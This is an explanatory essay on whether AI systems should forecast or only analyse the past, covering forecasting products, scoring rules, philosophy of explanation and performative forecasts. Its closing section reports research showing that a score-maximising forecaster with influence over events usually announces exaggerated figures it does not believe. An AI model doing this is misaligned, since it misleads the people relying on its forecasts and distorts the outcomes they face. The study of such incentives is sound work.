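# Should AI systems predict the future or only analyse the past and present?

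## The question, and what an AI system can say about the future

A forecast, or prediction, is a statement of how likely a future event is, usually a probability with a date by which anyone can check it. An analysis is an account of past and present facts and their causes, without probabilities for future events. AI systems can now produce both, so their designers must choose between letting a system estimate the chance of a war, an epidemic or a bank failure, and building an analysis-only system, which explains the past and present but declines to forecast. The choice matters most in crises, because early warnings are most useful then and because the people who hear them may act in ways that change the outcome.

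Customers are already buying AI forecasts. Mantic, a London company that adapts other laboratories' language models for forecasting, raised $25 million in September 2026. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reported one investor's statement that companies and government agencies were using the system and that hedge funds were especially keen. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported that Mantic has also worked for the British government. UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST, a model that forecasts political violence up to six months ahead. For The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, journalists asked the think-tank RAND to try its new AI system on Iran. The system estimated a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026.

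Private users can buy similar forecasts. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It answered 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best of these systems are now roughly level with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. That removes the simplest argument for restraint, that AI should not forecast because it cannot. But it does not show that every product on the market works. POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, an October 2026 investigation based on emails, military assessments and accounts from former employees, concluded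 that Rhombus Power, a firm with a US defence contract worth up to $200 million, often failed to deliver what it had advertised.

### Five kinds of output

Suppose a mid-sized bank's deposits fall from $20 billion to $18.4 billion in the first three weeks of a month. Its depositors are nervous, and so is the central bank, which could lend it money. An AI system could give any of them five different kinds of output.

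| Output | Definition | Example for the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysis | An account of past and present facts and their causes | Deposits have fallen 8% in three weeks. Most of the money belonged to companies with balances above the insured limit, and they began to leave after the bank disclosed losses on its bonds. |
| Scenario | A description of a possible future, with no probability attached | Two more large customers leave. The bank sells bonds at a loss to pay them, news of the loss spreads, and the regulator closes the bank over a weekend. |
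| Conditional forecast | A forecast of what happens if a stated action or event occurs | If the central bank lends against the bonds, the chance of failure within 30 days is 4%. If it does not, the chance is 20%. |
| Forecast | A statement of how likely a future event is | The chance that the bank fails within 30 days is 12%. |
| Recommendation | A statement of which answer or action the user should choose | Move the uninsured part of your company's deposit today. |

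Analysing the present can also be dangerous. In the spring of 2026 US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report, produced with the help of a chatbot, wrongly identified its cargo as material for nuclear weapons. The New Republic relayed the story from CNN in *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The error concerned what the ship was carrying at that moment, so a rule against forecasting would not have prevented it.

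Climate scientists have had to distinguish between scenarios, projections and forecasts for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, defines a scenario in *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* as a "plausible description of a possible future state of the world", not a forecast. In the same glossary, a projection becomes a forecast when someone calls it "most likely". By that standard, a system that called the weekend closure the most likely outcome would be forecasting, even if it gave no number.

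In climate science, a projection is a conditional forecast. IPCC (2018) distinguishes projections from predictions because a projection depends on an assumed path of emissions, which may or may not come about. In the bank example, the assumption is an emergency loan. Central banks tend to lend to banks that are already in trouble, so past records might show that banks with emergency loans fail more often than banks without them, even if every loan helped. A system that treats the loan as evidence about the bank's condition could therefore give a higher chance of failure with the loan than without it. An official deciding whether to lend needs to know what the loan itself would do, which is what the 4% and the 20% in the table describe. Astral Codex Ten raises the same problem for elections, and notes that FutureSearch has since added explicitly causal conditional forecasts. Nobody can fully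 grade these forecasts afterwards, because we only see what follows from the choice the central bank actually makes.

The plain forecast of 12% also depends on the chance of the loan. Suppose the system puts that chance at 50%, and the central bank's decision reveals nothing new about the commercial bank's health. The overall chance of failure is then 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20% = 12%. So the system has had to predict the central bank's decision as well as the commercial bank's fate. If the central bank is the customer, the 12% includes a guess about the customer's own decision, and an official may well find the two conditional figures more useful than their average.

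A forecast also needs terms clear enough that somebody can later check whether it came true. "Fails" could mean only that the regulator closes the bank, or it could include a forced sale to a rival, and the probabilities might differ a lot. In the test with the common cold, FutureSearch gave 7% and a second AI system gave 8.8%, while a human forecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question.

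A recommendation depends on what the user stands to gain or lose. If a company has $5 million above the insured limit, and uninsured depositors would lose a tenth of their money in a bank failure, a 12% chance of failure means an expected loss of 0.12 × 0.1 × $5 million, or $60,000. That easily justifies a few thousand dollars in fees for moving the money. A family whose savings are all insured can read the same forecast and sensibly do nothing.

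An analysis-only system would report the fall in deposits and its causes but decline to give the 12%, the 4% or the 20%. Its designers would have to decide whether to allow scenarios, which carry no probability but can frighten a depositor just as much. Other people would allow AI to predict. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, told a June panel hosted by Harvard Kennedy School (2026) that prediction should run up to the point of decision, where human judgment and responsibility take over. Astral Codex Ten similarly suggests that if a user asks whether to marry someone, an AI should not answer yes or no, but might put the chance of divorce within five years at 85%.

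### How to score a probability

Forecasters use numbers because words are often vague, and an expert who makes a vague forecast is hard to prove wrong. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified the "superforecasters" (people with a record of top accuracy in such contests), told the Harvard Kennedy School panel that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%.

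A numerical forecast is easier to check, though not from one case. Neither the bank's failure nor its survival over the 30 days would refute a forecast that it had a 12% chance of failing. Many forecasts are needed to check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated system gives each of a hundred banks a 12% chance of failing, about twelve should fail. But bank failures come in waves, so a hundred forecasts from one panic are a much weaker test than a hundred spread over many years.

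Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If 3% of troubled banks fail in an average month, a system that gives every troubled bank a 3% chance of failing that month is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts do not distinguish the banks that will fail from those that will survive. Good forecasts also need what Tetlock calls resolution, which means assigning high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to those that do not.

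The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

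Because the gap is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance. Reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, where lower is better. Exaggerating to 100% gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, and hedging down to 60% gives 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The property holds only if the forecast does not affect the outcome.

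Brier scores can be compared fairly only between forecasters who answer the same questions. If two banks in a hundred fail, a forecaster who answers 0% every time scores 0.02, close to the perfect score of 0, without warning of either failure. Since March 2026, ForecastBench, a leading public test of AI forecasters, has converted Brier scores to a scale called the Brier Index, on which a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50% and a perfect forecaster scores 100%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the conversion does not change the rankings.

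### How a language model arrives at a number

Most AI forecasters are general-purpose language models inside a program that takes them through a series of steps. The Forecasting Research Institute describes one such system, from the company Cassi AI, in which the program splits the question into sub-questions, such as how much of the bank's money is insured and how large its bond losses are. It then searches for documents and filters them for relevance and date, and the model reasons its way to a probability. Under the instructions printed in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), the model starts from a base probability and multiplies the odds for each separate factor. If 3% of banks in this position fail within a month, the odds are 3 to 97; tripling them for the uninsured deposits and raising them by half for the bond losses gives 13.5 to 97, or about 12%. Estimates vary between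 runs because the model may miss a key document or settle on the wrong base rate, so the program makes several and combines them. The merger forecaster in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) takes the median of five. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found a simple average hard to beat, but improved on it with a supervising model that looks for disagreements between runs and searches again to resolve them. It also found that language models hedge, giving perhaps 60% where 85% would be right, and corrected for this with a formula that pushes estimates away from 50%.

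### The main positions

Supporters of AI forecasting, including Astral Codex Ten, argue that it is useful and now good enough to rely on, at least for the kinds of question people have tested it on. In Telling the Future (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen withdraws an earlier verdict that language models cannot compete with the best humans. The same writer doubts that a probability helps anyone decide unless it comes with reasons.

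Brenner (2026) takes the opposite view in *Myth of the AI Oracle* and argues that prediction in human affairs claims knowledge nobody has. The philosopher Carissa Véliz is more concerned with power. In *The best books on Prophecy*, Véliz told Warburton that predictions are "closer to veiled commands" than to descriptions. On this view, the problem is that few rules bind the people who issue them.

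Some AI safety researchers fear systems that act in the world far more than systems that only estimate. They would build a pure predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would only compute the probabilities of answers. These researchers welcome forecasts but are wary of AI systems acting on them, so they don't fit either side of a simple debate over whether AI should predict.

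Another view is that nobody can separate a forecast from its effects. If depositors read that their bank has a 12% chance of failing and rush to withdraw their money, the forecast has helped to push the chance above 12%. Political forecasts carry a similar risk. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist that predictions of unrest, sound or not, will tempt some governments to crack down in advance. In April 2026 the UN's migration agency forecast how many Somalis would be displaced by drought, floods and fighting, and it published the figures with reduced geographical detail.

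## Whether analysis can be kept apart from prediction

The analysis-only position assumes that a system can explain why a bank is losing deposits without also predicting what will happen to the bank. That assumption conflicts with the account of explanation in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948), in which explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the facts of the case. When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room inside, and then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass. Anyone who knew the laws governing these changes beforehand could have predicted the drop. On this account, explanation and prediction use the same argument and differ only in whether the event has already happened, so an explanation that could not have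 served as a prediction is incomplete.

Many ordinary explanations fail this test. In the autumn of 1946, cotton prices fell so sharply that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago suspended trading. Newspapers traced the fall to a large speculator in New Orleans who had begun to sell, and to smaller ones who panicked and followed. Hempel and Oppenheim pointed out that this account relies on unstated regularities about supply and demand and about how people protect their money, which nobody could yet state precisely. The analysis of the troubled bank has the same form. If bond losses drove away some of the bank's uninsured customers, those who remain have the same reason to leave.

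An explanation of an event can lead to the wrong prediction. The philosopher Michael Scriven gave a medical example in 1959, which Wesley Salmon recounts in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989). Only people with untreated latent syphilis develop paresis, a late form of the disease, so untreated syphilis explains why a patient has paresis. But only about 25% of people with untreated latent syphilis ever develop it, so a doctor who had to say in advance whether a patient would get paresis should have said no, and would have been wrong about the patients who did.

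Hempel replied that untreated syphilis alone does not explain paresis, any more than buying a ticket explains winning a sweepstake. Salmon sided with Scriven and argued that an explanation has to cite facts that change the probability of the event, whether or not they make it likely. Untreated syphilis meets this condition because it raises the risk of paresis far above that of the general population. Taking vitamin C does not explain why a cold cleared up within a week, because nearly all colds do so with or without it.

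Salmon's version leaves less room for the analysis-only position than Scriven's example seems to. The paresis case shows that an explanation may not support a yes-or-no prediction, but it can still support a probabilistic one. A doctor who can explain one patient's paresis also has grounds to say that the next patient with untreated syphilis has a higher risk of it than other people, and with good records can put that risk at about one in four. Someone who explains an outcome may not know how large the cause's effect is, but is still committed to a claim about whether the cause makes the outcome more or less likely.

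Prediction without explanation is easier to find than explanation without prediction. People can predict a storm from a falling barometer, though the barometer doesn't cause the storm, and long before Newton, sailors could predict the tides from the moon without knowing why the two were linked. Designers could therefore build a system that predicts without explaining much more easily than one that explains but whose output has no bearing on the future.

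### Models that explain and models that predict

Statisticians have a practical reason for keeping the two tasks apart. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows that the best model for one can be the wrong model for the other. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected error = randomness in the outcome + bias² + variance

Bias is the error that comes from using the wrong model, and variance is the error that comes from estimating a model from limited data. Someone who wants to explain an outcome tries to remove bias, while someone who wants to predict it tries to reduce the total error and may accept some bias to do so. Suppose that large bond losses raise a bank's chance of failure by 2 percentage points, but failures are so rare that the estimate of this effect has a standard error of 5 points. For a bank with such losses, including the estimated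 effect adds 5² = 25 to the expected squared error, while leaving it out adds only 2² = 4, so the forecast is better without it even though the losses are a real cause of failure.

An accurate forecast does not prove that the reasons given for it are correct, and a sound explanation may forecast badly. Shmueli still wants scientists to predict more, because predictions check their theories. People can see whether a prediction succeeds or fails, but nobody can finally confirm an explanatory model, and contradicting one is hard. Shmueli and a co-author searched 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims. Only seven of those had modelled or tested predictions properly. Users of an analysis-only system would lose the same check. Its developers could keep it by having the system make forecasts in private, scoring them, and releasing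 only the analysis, though outsiders would have to trust the scores.

Prediction also requires explanation. A post on the Georgetown University provost's blog warns that models built without regard to causal mechanisms break down when circumstances change. A model trained on bank runs from when depositors queued at branches might badly underestimate how fast they can withdraw their money by phone.

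Which of the two a person needs depends on the decision. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with an official in a drought who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. The umbrella has no effect on the rain, so its owner needs only the chance of rain. The official needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. If π is the payoff, X the action and Y the outcome, the value of doing a little more of X is

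dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

Calculating the first term requires predicting Y. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X, is the effect of the action on the outcome. It is zero for the umbrella. The first term is zero for the rain dance, which is worthless unless it brings rain. A small depositor's decision at the troubled bank is close to the umbrella decision, because one withdrawal hardly affects the bank. The central bank needs both a prediction of how likely the bank is to fail and an estimate of how much a loan would help.

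Hip and knee replacements show how a prediction can be useful without an explanation. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for a patient who dies soon afterwards, and even an excellent explanation of a patient's arthritis would not identify who is at risk of that. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a model to the insurance records of 65,395 older Americans who had the surgery in 2010 and tested it on another 32,695. About 4% of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. In a simulation, giving those patients' operations to other eligible people avoided about 10,500 futile operations and redirected $158 million a year. It also delayed surgery for some 38,500 people who would have survived the year.

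### What a comparison with failed banks implies

Suppose an analysis-only system reports that a bank's deposit losses resemble those of banks that failed. Taken literally, this is a statement about the past. But Hempel and Oppenheim held that a resemblance explains something only if it relies, at least tacitly, on a general law. The obvious law here, which few depositors will miss, is that banks with such losses tend to fail.

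However, they will not learn how strong the tendency is. If 30 of 1,000 comparable banks failed within a month, and 24 of those 30 had lost deposits as fast as this one, this bank's chance of failure still depends on how many of the 970 survivors had similar losses.

| Survivors with similar losses | All banks with similar losses | Share of those banks that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 40 | 60% |
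| 176 | 200 | 12% |
| 776 | 800 | 3% |

The system's sentence is true in every row. In the bottom row, the losses don't help predict failure, because 80% of both survivors and failures had them. A nervous depositor could easily act as if the top row were true.

In the middle row, 88% of the banks with such losses survived, so an analyst could truthfully say that the losses resemble those of banks that survived or those of banks that failed. Choosing either description conveys a view of the bank's prospects that nobody can score afterwards.

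Instead of forecasting a 12% chance that a bank will fail within a month, the system could report that 24 of 200 banks with similar losses failed within a month. This is still analysis, and a reader only has to assume that the bank is like those 200 to turn it into the forecast. Sometimes the reader is better placed to judge whether it is, such as a central banker who has already decided to lend to the bank. But if the system has also found that the bank's bond losses are unusually large, a reader who sees only that failure rate will underestimate the risk.

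Whether the missing number matters depends on the decision the reader faces. The company stands to lose $500,000 of its uninsured deposit if the bank fails. If moving the money costs $5,000, the move is worthwhile at any chance of failure above 1%, so the company should move it in all three rows. If moving it also means breaking a loan agreement, at a total cost of $40,000, the threshold rises to 8%. The company should then move the money in the top two rows but not in the bottom one, and knowing only that the bank vaguely resembles failed banks doesn't help it decide.

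### Popper and the growth of knowledge

If analysis so often includes a forecast, the case for withholding forecasts can't rest on keeping the two apart. Another possible reason is epistemic humility, the view that people should not claim to know more than they do. Karl Popper made a famous argument of this kind against theories such as Marxism that claimed to have found laws of history. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, since anyone who knew a future discovery would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

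Popper claimed that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results (quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay on his 1957 preface).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains Popper's argument that success in predicting eclipses is no reason to expect success in predicting revolutions. Most scientific predictions are conditional (if X happens, Y will follow). Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and societies are none of these things. Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law, because a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change.

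These arguments are strong against anyone who claims to know where history must go, but much weaker against forecasts that only give probabilities. FutureSearch's system put the chance of halving Americans' colds by 2040 at 7%, and that estimate didn't require identifying the vaccine or drug that would do it. Popper's argument rules out describing the discovery in advance, but a forecaster can still estimate how often medicine has solved problems of this kind and how promising the current research looks. The resulting forecast will be very uncertain, and nobody can check it until 2040.

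Popper's argument hardly matters for the bank, because whether depositors leave in the next 30 days has little to do with scientific discovery. According to the same blog essay, Popper accepted this limit in the 1957 preface, where he allowed social predictions under stated conditions and rejected predictions of historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence those developments. His argument is therefore a reason to avoid predicting the content of future discoveries and to state wide uncertainty about the distant future, but not to withhold a forecast for next month. And a government planning a pension system or a power grid for 2060 has to assume something about future technology, whether or not an AI system helps.

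### Old data and new events

More recently, Felin and Sako argued in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* that AI is necessarily backward-looking because it learns from past data. People, in their view, can reason "counter to data" by doubting the evidence, forming a theory and running experiments to produce new evidence. Their example is Airbnb. In the 2000s, investors and hotel experts dismissed the idea that people would rent rooms in strangers' homes, and no data supported it. The founders reasoned that people would do so if a website could match them and create trust, then set out to prove it.

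Some of Felin and Sako's evidence is dated because it relies on simple puzzles that defeated language models of 2024 and earlier, such as working out how many sisters Alice's brother has. Their evidence from business holds up better. Venture capital investors who rely on data-driven tools tend to favour start-ups that resemble earlier ones, and such start-ups are less likely to become great successes. In start-up competitions, disagreement among the judges was the best predictor of a company's eventual value. But an AI system can use that disagreement as an input to make better forecasts.

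Airbnb is a weaker example than it looks, because Felin and Sako chose it knowing that it had succeeded. Many other founders must have defied the evidence and failed. An investor could also have forecast only a 2% chance of success for Airbnb and still have been right to back it. At those odds, a $100,000 stake that would be worth $20 million if Airbnb succeeded has an expected value of $400,000.

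Human forecasters, like language models, have data only from the past. Both can reason from causes, and a company that uses a language model can still run experiments. The argument against using language models to predict therefore holds only as a warning about new kinds of venture, where similar past cases are few and may mislead. For these ventures, a system should give past frequencies less weight and report more uncertainty.

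Brenner makes a similar argument about intelligence surprises. In 1962 the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger. Without photographs, CIA analysts relied on the fact that the Soviet Union had never done anything like placing offensive missiles in Cuba, and wrongly concluded that it had not done so. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake. In 1973 the head of Israel's military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it meant to. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. Brenner's most recent example is President Trump's certainty that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz.

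These examples show the danger of certainty, but they give little support to the analysis-only position. The CIA's mistake concerned what was already in Cuba, so it was a failure of analysis. In Israel, ample evidence about the present did not change the intelligence chief's mind, and more analysis might not have changed it either. Before Pearl Harbor, an officer who put the chance of an attack at even 5% would have had a strong reason to run the war game.

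Brenner cites Handel's paradox that the riskier a surprise attack seems, the less the victim expects it, and the less risky it becomes for the attacker. No data can remove this feature of surprise attacks. A forecaster can allow for it by taking reckless-looking attacks more seriously, but the attacker can also adjust to the forecast.

Brenner's comparison with the weather is also a reason to give uncertain forecasts rather than none. The meteorologist behind the "butterfly effect" concluded that precise forecasts for the very distant future were impossible, because small errors in measuring the present grow. Forecasters still publish a chance of rain for tomorrow. For a day many months ahead, they can use how often it rains at that time of year, and even this modest forecast is useful to somebody planning a wedding.

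### Withhold the number, or give an uncertain one

Brenner goes further at the end and describes the future as "not amenable to probabilistic quantification", unlike a casino, where the wheel or the deck limits the odds. This is in tension with Brenner's remark that warnings will remain probabilistic. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction between risk, where people can calculate the odds or learn them from many similar cases, and uncertainty, where the situation is too unusual for either. Roulette and fire insurance involve risk, but the fall of a government may be a case of uncertainty. There aren't many cases similar to Iran's from which to learn the odds, so on a strict Knightian view the 20% probability that RAND's system gave for the regime's collapse or replacement is a guess.

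The best philosophical argument against AI prediction is that a probability given to a unique political event cannot be tested, because the event cannot be repeated. One reply is that a forecaster's calibration can be measured across many unrelated political events, even though each is unique. Forecasting tournaments do this, and AI systems now do well in them on short-range questions. The reply fails where no such track record can exist, as with catastrophes that have never happened or questions that will take decades to settle.

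Another reply is that anyone who has to act must make a judgment about probability, even without naming a figure. Suppose that the failure of the troubled bank would do $1 billion of damage and that an emergency loan has an expected cost of $50 million. The loan is worth making if it reduces the chance of failure by more than 5 percentage points. An official who lends is acting as if the reduction were larger than that, and an official who refuses is acting as if it were smaller. A Knightian can fairly answer that officials do not need a single figure, because they can consider a range of probabilities and prefer an action that works tolerably well across it. But a system that gives them such a range is still making a forecast.

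An AI system can show epistemic humility either by withholding its estimate or by giving the estimate and showing how uncertain it is. Giving a probability such as 70% acknowledges limited knowledge, because someone who knew what would happen would say 0% or 100%.

A forecaster with no special knowledge of a troubled bank should start from the rate at which such banks fail. If 3% fail in a month, a forecast of 50% makes failure nearly seventeen times as likely as the record suggests, even though 50% can sound modest when evidence is scarce. Always forecasting 3% gives an expected Brier score of about 0.03, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50% (lower is better).

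A single figure also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. If 24 of 200 similar banks failed, the rate is 12%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 17%. If 3 of 25 failed, the rate is still 12%, but the interval is about 4% to 30%. A company with a threshold of 8% might act at once in the first case, but in the second it would have more reason to pay for further information before breaking its loan agreement. The interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, so a system should also warn the company if these banks may be a poor guide to its own.

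If a system has no similar cases, no credible account of the causes and no record on questions of the same kind, the range it can honestly give may run from almost 0% to almost 100%. Such a range is useless, and a scenario may help the reader more. A range is also useless if the question is so vague that people could not later agree on the answer. These are reasons to decline particular questions, such as who will govern Iran in 2060. A system that declined every forecast would also refuse a depositor asking about a bank with 200 close precedents.

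## The mathematics of forecasts that change what they forecast

Publishing a rain forecast doesn't change the chance of rain, but a forecast about people can change what they do, because they read it and react. A forecast that changes the likelihood of the event it describes is called a performative forecast. It is self-fulfilling if it helps make itself true, and self-defeating if it helps make itself false.

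In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false, as Perdomo recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). In a standard example, which Harel retells in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (2026), an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. The growers believe the forecast and switch their land to other uses, which prevents the glut. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, the "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which a sound bank fails because its depositors believe it will.

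### Why a correct forecast often exists

A forecaster may be able to allow for people's reaction to the forecast. Suppose that announcing a 30% chance of a glut would make the true chance 40%, while announcing 50% would make it 45%. The first figure is too low and the second too high, so some figure in between may be exactly right. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon proved that, under certain assumptions, such a figure always exists for elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* proved the same for markets that year.

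The proof uses a reaction function, the rule that gives the true probability of an event once a given forecast of it has been announced. The function can be drawn as a curve in a square, with the announced forecast along the bottom and the true probability up the side, both from 0 to 1. Wherever the curve meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the forecast is correct after people have reacted to it. The curve cannot start below the diagonal at the left edge, because no probability is less than 0, or end above it at the right edge, because no probability is more than 1. So if the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Mathematicians call the meeting point a fixed point, and the forecast there is self-consistent. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both 1954 papers used, extends the result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

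The proof shows that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it. Finding it takes more knowledge of readers than most forecasters have. Palacio-Vera points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast.

The curve may also have jumps. Harel's examples are shoppers who treat $39.99 and $40 as very different prices, and voters who read a forecast of 42.8752% as 43%. Some reactions are too inventive for anyone to include in the function beforehand. If a physicist announces that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it, an engineer may invent one that can. Some people also want to prove the forecaster wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins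 in which one player has to show his coin first, but they thought such behaviour unimportant in practice. Harel disagrees, and suggests that firms facing a price cap may produce less than the government's economists predicted to discredit the cap.

Jordan found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that, even without such people, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist in an otherwise well-behaved model economy unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

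The existence proof is most convincing for large crowds. The chance of a bank run probably rises fairly smoothly with the forecast if 100,000 depositors each have a different threshold for withdrawing their money, but it jumps if one official acts as soon as the forecast passes 50%.

### Three correct forecasts for one bank

Suppose that depositors shrug off any forecast of a run on their bank up to 30%, and that the true chance of a run within the month is then 10%. If the announced forecast is 70% or more, so many of them rush to withdraw their money that the chance is 95%. Between those two points it rises in a straight line, by 0.85 over a distance of 0.4, which is a slope of 2.125. For an announced forecast p between 0.3 and 0.7, the true chance is

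f(p) = 0.10 + 2.125 × (p − 0.3)

Setting f(p) equal to p gives 1.125p = 0.5375, so a forecast of about 48% is self-consistent. Forecasts of 10% and 95% are also self-consistent, because announcing either one leaves the chance at that value. The bank therefore has three correct forecasts.

They do not score equally well. The expected Brier score of a forecast p is

(p − f(p))² + f(p) × (1 − f(p))

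The squared gap is the forecaster's error. The rest of the score is the randomness left in the event, which is small when the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible. A self-consistent forecast has no error, so its whole score comes from that randomness.

| Announced forecast | True chance of a run | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.13 |
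| 48% | 48% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 95% | 0.11 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |

A forecaster who announced a 95% chance of a run at each of a hundred such banks would see about 95 runs, and one who announced 10% would see about ten. Both would be perfectly calibrated, but the first would have the better Brier score despite having caused about 85 more runs.

The 48% forecast is correct, but repeated corrections would move a nearby forecast away from it. Suppose depositors react only to the latest figure, and a forecaster publishes a corrected one every day. An honest forecaster who started at 45% would move to 42%, 35%, 21% and then 10%, while another who started at 50% would reach 95% after five corrections.

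This happens because the line is steeper than the diagonal in the middle. If the reaction function is nowhere that steep, there is only one self-consistent forecast, and daily corrections lead to it. Van Basshuysen argues in *Performative Power in Science* that a forecast's power to alter its target depends on its reach, its acceptance and its relevance to people. If one small depositor privately asks an AI system about the bank, the answer hardly affects the chance of a run, so the line is almost flat. The line could be very steep if most depositors saw the same answer on their phones at once.

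The number of correct forecasts also depends on the direction of the reaction. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers are hermits because each wants the road that the others will avoid. Hermits make the reaction function slope downwards, and a continuous line that slopes downwards can meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast, only once. Traffic therefore has only one correct forecast, although forecasters may struggle to find it.

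An analysis-only system would not escape the problem entirely, because a report of heavy withdrawals can also start a run.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually not honest

In the bank example, the forecaster at least gets the best score by honestly predicting a run that the forecast itself causes. That result depends on the flat stretches at either end of the line. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it is 0% or 100%. A forecaster who knows the reaction function and wants only a good score will therefore usually announce a figure they do not believe.

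Even a forecaster with modest influence over an event can improve its expected Brier score, where lower is better, by exaggerating. Because the score squares the error, a small exaggeration adds little to it, but can push the event noticeably closer to certainty. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 64% plus a fifth of the announced forecast. The only self-consistent forecast is 80%, since 64 + 16 = 80, and its expected score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Announcing 90% raises the true chance to 82% and lowers the expected score to 0.08² + 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.154.

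Oesterheld and colleagues give their own bank-run example, in which the chance of a run is a smooth function of the forecast, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent. A forecaster who announces a run with certainty makes it 94.6% likely and gets an expected Brier score of 0.054 (lower is better). The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% would each score 0.09. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

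In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), Chan similarly concluded that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues also showed that, for yes-or-no questions, rules can be designed to bring the best answer as close to a self-consistent one as the designer likes, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. No rule can do this for questions with more than two possible outcomes, such as whether a bank survives, merges or closes. A rule that rewarded only self-consistency would still leave the forecaster free to choose between 10% and 95%.

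### Forecasting each policy separately

When the reaction function jumps, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised example from the Covid pandemic. If the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, the government orders social distancing and the true chance becomes 0%. Otherwise, the government does nothing and the true chance is 100%. Every possible forecast is wrong because the reaction function jumps over the diagonal, where the forecast would equal the true chance.

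A correct answer exists once the forecaster gives a separate forecast for each policy:

- With no social distancing, the chance of many infections is 100%.
- With social distancing, it is 0%.

Suppose a forecaster predicts how many infections there will be with social distancing and how many without it. The government compares the two forecasts, orders social distancing, and sees few infections, as the forecaster predicted. Acting on the forecasts does not make either one false. This is a strong reason to prefer conditional forecasts wherever the reader controls the outcome.

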